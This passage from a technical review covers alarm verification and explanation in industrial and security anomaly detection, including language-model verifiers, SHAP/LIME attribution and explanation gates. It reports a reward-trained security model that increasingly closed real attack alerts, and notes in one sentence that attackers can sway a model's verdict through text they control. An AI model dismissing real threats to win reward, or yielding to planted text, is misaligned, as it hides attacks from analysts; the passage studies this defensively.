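Losing none of the 25 attacks is encouraging, but the true loss rate could still be as high as about 11 percent. On three new simulations, the pipeline kept 57 percent of the attacks, again with 5.8 false alarms a day, but the model discarded four attacks. Canale therefore treats the perfect result as specific to the first three simulations.

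The 61 percent also combines two very different results. The pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks (88 percent) of the types Canale had tuned the rules for, but only 14 of 81 attacks (17 percent) of other types. The model erased none of the attacks in these simulations, so the earlier stages caused the difference. A company that faced mostly unfamiliar attacks could expect a detection rate much closer to 17 percent than to 61, and a better verifier would not raise it.

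Results on real logs were poor. Canale ran the detection stages on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had staged attacks. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the pipelines produced only one alert that detected the testers, and its evidence covered 19 of 169 recorded cases. On recordings of programs and files from an American defence research project, one pipeline detected all three labelled attacks within about two and a half minutes, but it raised 109 false alarms a day. No pipeline detected any of these attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day.

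The Los Alamos data contain only one kind of log and no tables showing who owns each device, so the pipeline had little to combine. The simulation supplies all the logs and tables, and Canale describes its positive results as best cases. The tests on real logs covered only detection, so all the evidence about the language model's verdicts comes from simulations.

### How much a verifier may discard

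Applied to a single candidate, the break-even test shows how sure a verifier should be before it discards anything. If the candidate is real with probability p and a missed fault is C times as bad as a false alarm, discarding it pays only if p × C is less than 1 − p, which means

p < 1 / (1 + C)

A confidence floor is the lowest confidence at which the verifier may discard a candidate as a false alarm. If the stated confidence is accurate, a floor of 0.7 allows the verifier to discard candidates that have up to a 30 percent chance of being real. That makes sense only if a missed fault is no more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. With a floor of 0.9, the limit is 9 times as bad. If a plant's operators consider a missed fault 500 times as bad, they would need a floor of 0.998.

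The confidence that models stated in these studies is not nearly accurate enough for that. Canale measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where zero is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18. A smaller model that Canale had trained for the task stated a confidence of 0.9 on every alert, because every example in its training data had that value, so the floor of 0.9 had no effect on it. One version of the model dismissed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. A designer could instead calculate the confidence from the verifier's past record on labelled candidates, as with the p-values for detectors, but a floor as high as 0.998 would require many labelled examples.

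Training can teach a verifier the wrong balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Canale trained the small model further with rewards. The model received 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending one to an analyst, and −1 for closing a real attack and 0.5 for sending one to an analyst. If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and sending it on earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. These rewards treat missing an attack as only 1.5 times as bad as sending an analyst a false alarm.

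In all six training runs, the model became more likely to wrongly close alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. It closed 43 to 86 percent of them, compared with 36 percent before this training. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but could not confirm it. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples worked better and reduced the share of these alerts wrongly closed to 13 percent.

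A rule that lets severe signals skip the verifier does not depend on the model's confidence. In the complete pipeline, such a rule kept the verifier from dismissing four out of five detected attacks. The bypass works only if the severity score is good evidence of a fault, as with the upper threshold in a two-threshold design. Attackers can also sway a model's verdict through text they control, which is another reason to let a fixed rule handle the most dangerous alerts.

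Some attacks were still detected after the model wrongly closed an alert because they had more than one. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but in the first three simulations every one of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. This redundancy also made more work for analysts, who had to open about four case files for each detected attack. Canale notes that a real company would need to merge related alerts into incidents. If the model then gave one verdict per incident, a single mistake could hide the whole attack from analysts, as with the grouped findings in the website study.

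The designer can also let the verifier abstain. In *ALARM*, several models describe a scene, reason about it and then reflect on their first answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of each step and of all three together, and apply the method to smart-home videos and pictures of wounds. A control room could use such a measure to decide which candidates a person should see.

Suppose that the verifier in the worked example sorts the day's 100 false candidates and 0.95 real faults as follows. The division is invented.

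| Verifier's answer | False candidates | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 5 | 0.80 |
| Unsure | 15 | 0.11 |
| Harmless | 80 | 0.04 |

If the plant discards the cases on which the language model abstains, the operator sees 5 false alarms and 0.80 faults a day. If the plant sends those cases to the operator, the figures rise to 20 false alarms and 0.91 faults. Sending them is therefore worthwhile if a missed fault does more harm than about 136 false alarms and the operator has time for 15 more false alarms a day.

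Disagreement between repeated answers is an easy measure of uncertainty, but it misses errors that the model makes every time. When Canale repeated one set of 169 verdicts, none changed. Different models can also share such errors, as the nine models in Kohli's panel did.

A designer might also let the verifier decide only the kinds of candidate on which it has performed well. Sun and colleagues break down the results for their detailed prompt by type of vulnerability.

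| Type of finding | False findings removed | Real findings kept |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 10 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Command injection | 0 of 4 | 18 of 18 |
| File inclusion | 0 of 1 | 18 of 18 |

All ten false findings that the model removed concerned SQL injection, an attack on a website's database. The model also discarded 13 of the 18 real findings of that type, because a harmless request and a real attack can produce the same database error. Preventing the model from rejecting SQL injection findings would keep those 13, but the model would then remove no false findings.

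## How an alarm is explained, and how often the explanation is right

An operator who receives an alarm has to find out where in the plant to look. The anomaly score helps little, because it usually describes the plant as a whole. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) warned that an analyst with too much information may fail to recognise a real anomaly even after the detector has flagged it. An attribution ranks the sensors and actuators by how much each contributed to the alarm, which narrows the search.

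An attribution can be faithful to the detector and still point to the wrong device. Suppose an attacker falsifies a tank's level reading, and the control system responds by opening a valve. If the resulting flow raises the anomaly score most, a faithful attribution ranks the flow meter first, although the operator needs to know about the level sensor. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, cautions that two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, describe associations within a model, which do not by themselves establish a cause.

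### Ranking by prediction error

For a detector that predicts the next readings, the simplest attribution ranks the sensors by the squared gap between the measurement x and the prediction x̂:

error of sensor j = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

If the detector predicts a level of 0.5 on a standard scale and the sensor reports 0.9, the squared error is 0.16. If it predicts a flow of 0.4 and the sensor reports 0.5, the squared error is 0.01, so the level ranks first. This ranking takes almost no extra computation, because the detector has already calculated the errors. It does not work for DeepSVDD, which does not predict sensor values.

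### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, a widely used program, applies them to the output of a model. Let v(S) be the anomaly score when the sensors in the set S have their current readings and all the others have normal ones. With n sensors, the share of sensor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

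where the sum covers every set S that leaves out sensor i, and |S| is the number of sensors in the set. Imagine switching the sensors from normal to current readings one at a time, in random order. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the sensors in S switch before sensor i, and the second is the rise in the score when sensor i switches. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise that sensor i causes.

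The next table gives invented scores for a level sensor and a flow meter.

| Sensors with their current readings | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Level only | 4 |
| Flow only | 2 |
| Both | 9 |

If the level switches first, it raises the score by 3, and if it switches second, by 7. Its Shapley value is the average, 5. The flow raises the score by 1 if it switches first and by 5 if it switches second, so its value is 3. The two values add up to 8, the whole rise from 1 to 9. Switching each reading alone would raise the score by 3 and 1, a total of 4. The other 4 points come from the combination, and the method splits them equally between the two readings.

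The number of sets doubles with each added sensor or actuator. A plant with 51 of them has more than two quadrillion sets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. For some models, such as groups of decision trees, a shortcut gives the exact values.

The missing readings also have to be replaced with something. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) reviews the usual options. Replacing each reading with its average can bias the result, and the average for a pump that is always fully on or off is a state the pump is never in. Drawing values from past data as if the sensors were independent can combine a closed valve with a strong flow. The detector then scores states that the plant never enters, and those scores affect the ranking.

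### Counterfactuals and the choice of a normal state

A counterfactual explanation shows how much the score would have changed if one reading had been normal. In the example, a normal level would have reduced the score by 7, from 9 to 2, and a normal flow would have reduced it by 5, to 4. This needs only one extra run of the detector per sensor. But the changes add up to 12, more than the total rise of 8, because each one includes all 4 points from the combination. The program can also start from the normal state and insert one current reading at a time, which raises the score by 3 for level and 1 for flow. With two sensors, each sensor's Shapley value is the average of its two changes.

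All of these results depend on which normal state the program uses for comparison. For example, a pumping station might normally run with a flow of 10 and a pressure of 2, or with a flow of 20 and a pressure of 4. If the flow is 20 and the pressure is 2, the flow is wrong compared with the first state and the pressure is wrong compared with the second. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) recommends comparing the anomaly with the nearest normal point, because that gives the simplest explanation. But the operator may have selected a different state, so if the plant keeps a record of commands, it would be better evidence of which state to use.

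### Local linear models

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the readings, runs the model on each, and fits a linear equation to the results. It then ranks the sensors by their coefficients. LEMNA, developed for security applications, fits a mixture of linear equations and favours similar coefficients for neighbouring inputs, such as successive readings. Both work with any model the engineer can run repeatedly.

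A LIME coefficient measures how sensitive the output is to a reading, so a normal reading can have a large coefficient. Suppose the score rises by 10 for each unit of pressure and by 2 for each millimetre that the level falls. If the pressure is normal and the level is 20 mm too low, the level explains the alarm, but the pressure has the larger coefficient. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2022) criticises LIME for this and proposes estimating how much each reading would have to change to make the observation likely.

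*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) proves more generally that when Shapley values, LIME or integrated gradients (a method described below) explain a prediction, the explanation does not depend on how far the prediction was from the measurement. If a model predicts a flow of 5 from a pump's speed, the explanation is the same whether the meter reads 5 or 50. Explaining the difference between the prediction and the measurement does not help, because the measurement is a constant and cancels out when the method compares two outputs. Explaining the squared error does make the explanation depend on the measurement.

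Running the model more often does not necessarily improve LIME either. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME, on four general datasets, with linear explanations that satisfy an extra constraint. The constrained explanations had a smaller error with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

### Gradients

A reading's gradient is how quickly the score changes as that reading changes. A saliency map, in the version used for plant data, multiplies each reading by its gradient. Integrated gradients average each reading's gradient along a straight path from a normal state to the current one, then multiply that average by the reading's change from normal. For example, a score might be the square of a single reading that is normally 0 and is now 3. The gradient is now 6, so the saliency map gives 3 × 6 = 18. The average gradient along the path is 3, so integrated gradients give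 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the rise in the score.

These methods need access to the model's internals. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer compared methods for industrial control systems (ICS). They calculated 200 gradients per explanation for integrated gradients, and 50 for a version of the saliency map that averages over noisy copies of the readings.

| Method | What it needs | Work for each explanation |
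|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A prediction for each sensor | Almost none |
| Counterfactual | A detector to run and a normal state | One run per sensor |
| Shapley values | A detector to run and normal readings | A sample of up to 2ⁿ sets |
| LIME and LEMNA | A model to run | Many runs and a fitted equation |
| Saliency map | Access to the model's gradients | One gradient calculation |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a normal state | Often 200 gradient calculations |

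*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adapted several explanation methods to network traffic and timed the adapted versions. Integrated gradients took about 55 milliseconds per explanation, SHAP between 0.25 and 2 seconds, and LIME about 1.7 seconds. Any of these is fast enough for 100 alarms a day. Explaining all 10,000 windows in the worked example at 2 seconds each would take about five and a half hours.

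The same study replaced a neural network's inputs with their averages and measured how well each method's ranking of the inputs matched the resulting changes in output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, LIME scored 0.28 with its standard settings and −0.07 with the adapted ones. Integrated gradients ranked second of four methods with standard settings and third with adapted ones. Because the results depend on the settings, a plant cannot safely choose a method from someone else's comparison.

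### A test on 156 manipulations

Fung and colleagues tested whether attributions identify the device that an attacker has manipulated. They took 47 attacks from SWaT and WADI, a water-distribution test plant at the same university. These attacks included 67 manipulations, because some changed several devices. They added 89 manipulations from a simulated chemical plant, changing one sensor or actuator in each run.

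Earlier studies had been encouraging but small. One used the highest prediction errors to locate eight of ten SWaT attacks, and another tested two attacks. Fung and colleagues trained five detectors. Two (AR and PASAD) model each sensor separately. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that predict the next state of the whole plant from the last 50 readings.

The next table shows where the manipulated device ranked by prediction error, or by PASAD's equivalent, when the detector first flagged the attack.

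| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the CNN, the top-ranked device was the wrong one in 61 percent of detected cases. AR and PASAD did worse, probably because they cannot account for a flow changing only in response to the level. They also had looser thresholds, which flagged about 0.5 percent of normal readings. If false flags were independent and the plant recorded one reading a second, a ten-minute attack would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one false flag. Some of their detections may therefore have been false flags that happened to occur during an attack, and the device rankings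 in those cases would be unrelated to it.

AvgRank is the average of the manipulated device's rank divided by the number of devices. A value of 0.187 corresponds to about ninth or tenth place among 51 devices, and random guessing would give about 0.5. The measure lets researchers combine results from plants of different sizes, but it doesn't show how the ranks are spread. The GRU has the best AvgRank, yet it put the right device first less often than the CNN. It also detected the fewest manipulations, and the ones it missed may have been harder to attribute.

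The more elaborate methods had looked better in a preliminary test. Fung and colleagues took normal data that the model predicted perfectly, changed one input by two standard deviations, and checked where each of eight methods ranked that input. On SWaT with the CNN, prediction error ranked it 16th on average. Saliency maps and SHAP ranked it between second and third, and LEMNA about fourth. These three methods went on to the test with attacks, where all did worse than prediction error at the moment of detection. With the CNN, their AvgRanks were 0.257, 0.224 and 0.246, compared with 0.187 for prediction error.

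### Why the time of detection matters

When a detector flags an attack in its first few seconds, most of the 50 readings in the model's input still come from normal operation, so the attribution is based on little evidence. If the detector flags the attack late, other parts of the plant have had time to respond. In one SWaT attack, a false chemical reading shut down part of the purification process. The GRU flagged the attack more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had drifted too. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes the same pattern in other systems of connected components, where the root cause deviates at the start but later symptoms in other components can become more severe.

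Fung and colleagues grouped the detected manipulations by delay. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN, where lower is better.

| Time steps before detection | Manipulations | Prediction error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

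Every method explained attacks poorly when they were detected early. Saliency maps and SHAP were less accurate for attacks detected late than for those detected in the middle period, while prediction error and LEMNA were most accurate for the late ones. The delay may not be the whole reason for these differences, because the groups contain different attacks and the middle group has only ten.

A better comparison uses the same attacks and changes only the input. When Fung and colleagues used the 50 readings starting at the beginning of the attack, LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 for the LSTM. Among 51 devices, the CNN's improvement would move the manipulated device from about 12th or 13th place to sixth. The results for prediction error hardly changed, and were slightly worse for two of the three networks.

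An operator facing a new alarm does not know when the attack began. An engineer investigating afterwards can try different starting times on the plant's stored data, and Fung and colleagues suggest using attributions this way. LEMNA was about as accurate for manipulations that the CNN had missed as for those it had detected, so it could help an engineer who already knows from other evidence that something went wrong.

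### Harder attacks and combined rankings

The best method also depends on what the attacker changes. With inputs that began at the start of the attack, prediction error had an AvgRank of 0.15 to 0.16 for manipulated sensors but more than 0.30 for actuators. LEMNA scored 0.034 for actuators with a continuous range of settings and about 0.25 to 0.29 for those with only a few states, such as a valve that is open or closed. One likely reason is that the methods treat these states as ordinary numbers. LEMNA also did worse when an attack involved several devices, scoring about 0.25, compared with 0.07 for a single device.

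Gradual attacks were harder still. In the simulated chemical plant, the CNN took an average of 200 seconds to detect a sudden false reading and 1,232 seconds to detect a slow drift to the same value. LEMNA's AvgRank worsened from 0.117 for sudden attacks to 0.551 for gradual ones, which is no better than guessing, while prediction error's AvgRank worsened from 0.075 to 0.147. These averages cover only five sensors, but an attacker who knows about the detector could well choose a slow drift.

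Since the methods fail on different attacks, Fung and colleagues combined three of them after putting their results on a common scale:

for a sensor: prediction error + saliency map + LEMNA

for an actuator: prediction error + β × (saliency map + LEMNA)

A β above 1 gives more weight to the two methods that work better on actuators. On average, the combination beat each method alone, including when the calculation began at detection. It worked best with β = 2.5 and a wait of 25 to 50 seconds after detection. The system can still raise the alarm immediately and add the ranking when it is ready. Fung and colleagues chose the weight and the delay using the same attacks they used to evaluate the combination, so the gain at a new plant is likely to be smaller.

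### What seven practitioners thought

Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners, recruited by email and LinkedIn, how useful an imperfect ranking would be. They showed the practitioners a sample ranking from a 34-device version of SWaT, then asked them to rate hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The error rates below are the percentage of cases in which a list would leave out the manipulated device.

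| Devices shown | High error | Medium error | Low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 devices, which could never omit the right one, scored only 2.43.

In Fung and colleagues' survey, participants rated shorter lists higher than longer ones when both had an error rate of 10 percent or both had 30 percent. At 10 percent, a list of five devices scored 4.14 and a list of twenty scored 3.14. The longer list scored higher only at 5 percent, by 0.14 points, which is the effect of one person changing a rating by one point. Fung and colleagues report that participants preferred longer lists with low error rates, but the longer lists in the survey also had lower error rates, so this preference may not be due to length.

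The ratings support the conclusion that these seven people cared a great deal about errors. The average rating for a list of five devices fell from 4.14 to 1.57 as the error rate rose from 10 to 50 percent, a far larger drop than one participant could cause. Seven people cannot show what operators in general would want, especially since most of them worked in security or engineering and only one reported a role supervising operators.

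The paper also concludes that operators would probably find its best method moderately useful. That method's performance on SWaT roughly matches the medium error rates, at which only the 20-device list reached an average rating of 3. Rating a hypothetical list does not test whether it would help someone find a fault faster.

### Newer methods

*ShaTS* adapts Shapley values to time series by grouping the readings before it calculates each one's share of the anomaly score. Suppose the score rises by 6 points only if two successive level readings and one flow reading are all abnormal. Ordinary Shapley values give each reading 2 points, which add up to 4 for the level sensor and 2 for the flow sensor. The level sensor gets twice the credit only because it has two readings. Treating its readings as one group gives each sensor 3 points. Grouping by sensor also reduces the number of shares to calculate,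 since a window of ten readings from each of 51 devices has 510 inputs but only 51 groups.

ShaTS can also group the inputs by moment, to show when the abnormality occurred, or by stage of the process. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that it explained anomalies in SWaT better than SHAP and used less computation. This is a modest achievement, because SHAP did worse than plain prediction error at the moment of detection in the earlier test. Grouping also does not solve the problem of early detection, because a window that is mostly normal contains little evidence, however it is divided.

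Adapting an explanation method to time series does not guarantee that its explanations will be accurate. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tested explanations on artificial data in which the important inputs were known. Two versions of SHAP adapted to time series ranked important moments only slightly better than chance. LIME was one of the two best methods at this task but the worst on tabular data.

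Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, address attacks on several devices. Their method resembles LIME, but its equation also has a term for each pair of devices:

ŷ = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Here b is a constant and wᵢ is the effect of device i alone. Each device also has a short list of numbers, vᵢ. To get the effect of a pair, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. With 51 devices there are 1,275 pairs, but if each list has five numbers, the program needs to learn only 255 numbers to cover them.

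When the detector flags an anomaly, which is when an operator would need the ranking, Avdalović and colleagues generate altered readings and fit the equation to them. They report an average improvement of about 20 percent over SHAP and LEMNA on attacks that involve several devices. If that is a relative gain, it would lower an AvgRank of 0.25 to 0.20, or about tenth place among 51. To compare their method with the others, they combine the single and pair effects into one score per device, so an operator who saw only that score would not learn which pair was behaving oddly.

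Recent results on SWaT vary widely. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) models how changes in one component affect the others, and reports that its model ranked the main cause first 78 percent of the time, against 49 percent for integrated gradients. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports much weaker results for 24 attacks, with the top three devices including all the correct ones in seven attacks, some in another seven, and none in ten. Differences in timing could explain part of such a gap, so an engineer should test any method on the windows that the plant's own detector flags.

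The choice of detector can also affect the explanations. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of industrial sound recordings, a model trained with parts of its input hidden detected slightly fewer anomalies than the ordinary version. But its explanations were more faithful and located the abnormal sound more precisely in time.

### Turning a ranking into prose

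A program can also describe an alarm in sentences. *AnoMili* (2022) does this for the data bus that connects equipment on military aircraft. After it flags a message, one part of the program ranks the most influential features and another identifies the device that sent the message. A translation model then converts the activity on the bus into a description of what the aircraft was doing and what triggered the alarm.

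In a water plant, a designer could give a language model the ranking, the recent readings, the maintenance log and the operating manual. The model might write that the tank level fell by 20 mm in ten seconds while the inlet was open and the outlet shut, that the log has no record of work on the tank, and that the recommended check in the manual is to compare the sensor with the gauge on the tank wall. This takes one call to the model, plus the computation for the ranking, and saves the operator from interpreting a list of device codes.

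However, fluent prose can make a wrong ranking more convincing. If the flow meter ranks first only because it responded to a false level reading, the model may write a plausible account of a faulty flow meter. Giving the model the ten highest-ranked devices and their readings would help somewhat, but in the test by Fung and colleagues, the manipulated device was missing from the top ten in more than a quarter of detected cases. Checking that every reading and log entry in the text exists would catch invented evidence but, as in Canale's tests, would not catch misjudgements.

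## Requiring an explanation that passes a test

An explanation gate lets a candidate alarm proceed only if its explanation passes a stated test. It can therefore stop an alarm, unlike the score that the WaXAI team was developing, which would only serve as advice to the operator.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such a rule. A program gives each explanation a quality score φ, and the system withholds the prediction if φ is below a threshold τ. In a plant, the system could respond to a failed test by discarding the candidate or by passing it to a person with a warning. Passing it on takes only that person's time, whereas discarding it means missing the fault if it is real.

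The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. On sleep recordings, Stradiotti and colleagues found that ranking explanations by confidence put a good one above a bad one only 24 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A program trained to recognise bad explanations ranked them correctly 77 percent of the time. These figures relate to the quality of the explanations, not the accuracy of the predictions, and the study assessed that quality partly with simulated human judgements.

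### Four ways to test an explanation

The most direct test is to replace the readings identified as the cause with normal values and run the detector again. In the earlier example with a tank level and a flow meter, the anomaly score was 9. Suppose the alarm threshold is 3. Replacing the level reading lowers the score to 2, so an explanation that attributes the alarm to the level passes. An explanation that attributes it to the flow fails, because replacing the flow reading lowers the score only to 4.

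This test can reject a good explanation when two sensors carry the same information. In *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection*, Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed (2025) studied a neural network that detects small earthquakes from ground movement in three directions. Its F1 score was 0.964 with all three channels and 0.955 or 0.966 when they blanked out one of the two horizontal channels, depending on which one. The score barely changed because the other horizontal channel showed much the same signal. A designer therefore has to restore related sensors together.

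Another test runs several explanation programs and passes the candidate only if they agree, for instance if two out of three rank the same sensor first. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that different methods routinely give conflicting attributions for the same model, so a strict rule could reject many real faults. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares explanations of equally accurate models and concludes that agreement does not guarantee a correct explanation, but low agreement is a clear warning.

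If a language model writes the explanation, a program can check that every event cited in the explanation exists, concerns the right device and falls in the right period. A model can still misjudge events that exist, as Canale's tests showed.

Finally, a program can check whether the data match the fault named in the explanation. For example, the flow balance described earlier as a filter can confirm or refute a leak. This check compares the explanation with the plant's actual behavior, whereas restoring readings and comparing explainers only test whether the explanation fits the detector.

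### Ex-CYDER: comparing two accounts of one decision

Ex-CYDER is an explanation gate for distributed energy resources, the solar panels, batteries and other small power sources connected to a grid. Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu (2026), in *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks*, describe how it works:

1. A program near the equipment flags suspicious network traffic and sends its alerts to a central server every 60 seconds.
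2. The server extracts the decision rule behind each verdict, which is a list of conditions such as a packet rate above some limit.
3. SHAP ranks the features of the traffic by how much they contributed to the same verdict.
4. The server compares the rule with the ranking. Overlap measures how many features they share, direction measures whether those features push the verdict the same way, and coverage measures how much of the total SHAP importance the shared features account for.
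5. The server combines the three into a consistency score. It labels alerts that reach 50 percent as verified and sends the others for additional analyst review.

*CyTReX* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) adapts the score for a follow-up system, giving overlap a weight of 0.45, direction 0.10 and coverage 0.45. An alert with an overlap of 0.6, a direction score of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.7 would score 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.315 = 0.635 and pass. An alert with an overlap of 0.2, a direction score of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.3 would score 0.325 and fail, even though the rule and the ranking agree completely on direction.

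The team tested Ex-CYDER on 250 samples of labelled traffic, which produced 121 malicious events. The average consistency was 44.6 percent. Of the alerts, 54.5 percent passed and 45.5 percent failed, which fits 66 and 55 of the 121 events. If these counts are right, nearly all the failed alerts were real attacks, and discarding them would have lost almost half of the attacks. Ex-CYDER instead sends them to an analyst, which avoids this loss but doesn't reduce the number of alerts to examine.

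The classifier had a precision and recall above 99 percent in the team's earlier work, and the gate does not change its classifications. Popoola and colleagues conclude that Ex-CYDER reduces redundant or low-confidence alerts, but they did not measure the gate's effect on false alarms or missed attacks. The many failures may occur because the classifier, LightGBM, adds up the output of many decision trees, so a short rule may summarize even a correct decision poorly.

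CyTReX gives the rule, the ranking and other evidence to a language model, which lists the most likely attacks. The model's first choice exactly matched the true label for four of six attack types without the rule and the ranking, and for two with them. When Popoola and colleagues also added information from public databases of attack methods, only one matched exactly, though they count some of the others as close in meaning, such as "denial of service" for a forced restart. Six cases are too few to prove much, but the explanation did not appear to improve the verdict.

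### A rule made from SHAP values

Abdullin and colleagues measured the effect of an explanation rule. Their original rule reported an earthquake if the network's probability for either P or S seismic waves was at least 0.87. The new rule averages the absolute SHAP values of the three channels for both waves and reports an earthquake if the average is at least 0.18.

On 4,500 recordings of earthquakes and 4,500 of noise, the new rule reduced missed events from 186 to 140 and raised false alarms from 45 to 50. Over 50 random splits of the data, the average F1 score rose from 0.967 to 0.973. In the worked example, the same error rates would mean about 11 more false alarms and 0.01 more events found a day. The new rule would then be worthwhile only if a missed event did more harm than about 1,100 false alarms.

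Abdullin and colleagues call this gating, but the rule replaces the probability threshold, so it can recover events the threshold missed. It is also unclear whether the explanation causes the improvement. The SHAP values for one wave add up to the difference between the network's output on the real signal and its output on a blank one. When all six values are positive, their average is therefore one sixth of the difference between the sum of the two waves' outputs and the sum of the blank outputs. The improvement may come from using both waves instead of only the stronger one. Adding the two probabilities would be a fairer baseline, and it needs no explanation program.

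### A symbolic verifier for named faults

CloudAnoAgent uses a language model to name a server fault, then checks that fault against the server's measurements and logs. Zou, Jiang and colleagues (*Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, 2025) built it from three language-model agents and a symbolic verifier, an ordinary program with fixed rules. The first agent watches measurements such as processor and memory use. If it flags something, a second agent reads the log entries from the same period, and a third combines the two reports and names a fault.

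The verifier accepts the named fault only if the metrics satisfy that fault's rule and the logs match its pattern. For cryptocurrency-mining malware, a simplified version of the rules requires at least 24 of the last 30 processor readings to be above 85 percent, and at least six different clues in the log, such as the name of a known mining program. If either check fails, the system tries the other faults on its list until one passes both checks, and abstains if none has passed after a set number of attempts.

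The team tested the system on 1,252 cases, each with 450 seconds of measurements and log entries. The cases cover 28 kinds of fault or attack and 16 harmless activities that look like faults, such as nightly backups. Language models generated most of the data because many of the faults would be dangerous to reproduce on real servers. Human reviewers helped check the data. The next table gives averages over several models or methods.

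| System | Normal cases flagged | Recall | Scenario identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional methods, measurements only | 71.8% | 68.1% | 50.0% |
| Language model with a single prompt | 62.6% | 87.1% | 62.6% |
| CloudAnoAgent without the verifier | 16.9% | 92.0% | 73.2% |
| CloudAnoAgent with the verifier | 12.9% | 93.1% | 76.3% |

Zou and colleagues therefore measured the verifier's effect separately. Dividing the work among three agents lowered the false-alarm rate by about 46 percentage points, and adding the verifier lowered it by another four. The verifier helped most with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the model that raised the most false alarms, lowering its rate from 24.1 to 14.9 percent. With GPT-4o, the rate fell only from 10.4 to 9.3 percent.

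The slight rise in recall may come from the retries, which can change a verdict, or from chance, because a language model's answers vary between runs.

The harmless cases were chosen to look like faults, so they resemble a detector's false candidates more closely than ordinary normal data does. In the worked example, which has 100 false candidates a day, CloudAnoAgent would raise about 17 false alarms a day without the verifier and 13 with it.

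The rules cover the same faults as the test, so the results don't show how the verifier handles a fault missing from its list. The system was also less accurate with a longer list. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it identified every scenario correctly when there were five possibilities, but only 79 percent with the full list.

### One false alarm removed and one fault lost

Suppose a server is converting a batch of videos. Its processor use is above 85 percent in 28 of the last 30 readings, and the language model flags mining malware as a possible cause. The metric rule holds, but the log pattern fails because the log contains only two of the clues, a remote login and a firewall entry, both of which are routine. The rules for other faults also fail because the log contains no timeouts, crashes or failed logins. The system therefore abstains. If operators receive only confirmed faults, the gate has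 removed a false alarm.

The next day the server's cooling fan fails. The processor slows down to avoid overheating, so the ordinary workload now takes up more than 85 percent of its capacity. The model again flags possible mining, the log again contains a remote login and a firewall entry, and no rule describes a failed fan. The system therefore abstains, as it did before, and the server shuts down an hour later.

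The gate treats the two days alike because it checks only for evidence of a known fault, even though the log also recorded the video job on the first day. A safer gate would discard a candidate only if it matched a rule for a harmless activity. It would label anything that matched no rule as unidentified and send it to the operator. Zou and colleagues list the usual measurements and log entries for all 16 harmless activities, so an engineer could write those rules in the same way.

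If the list omitted a fifth of a plant's faults, and the gate rejected all of those plus 7 percent of the rest, recall in the worked example would fall from 0.95 to 0.71. The plant would also lose the main advantage of anomaly detection over signature detection.

### Faithful explanations of wrong scores

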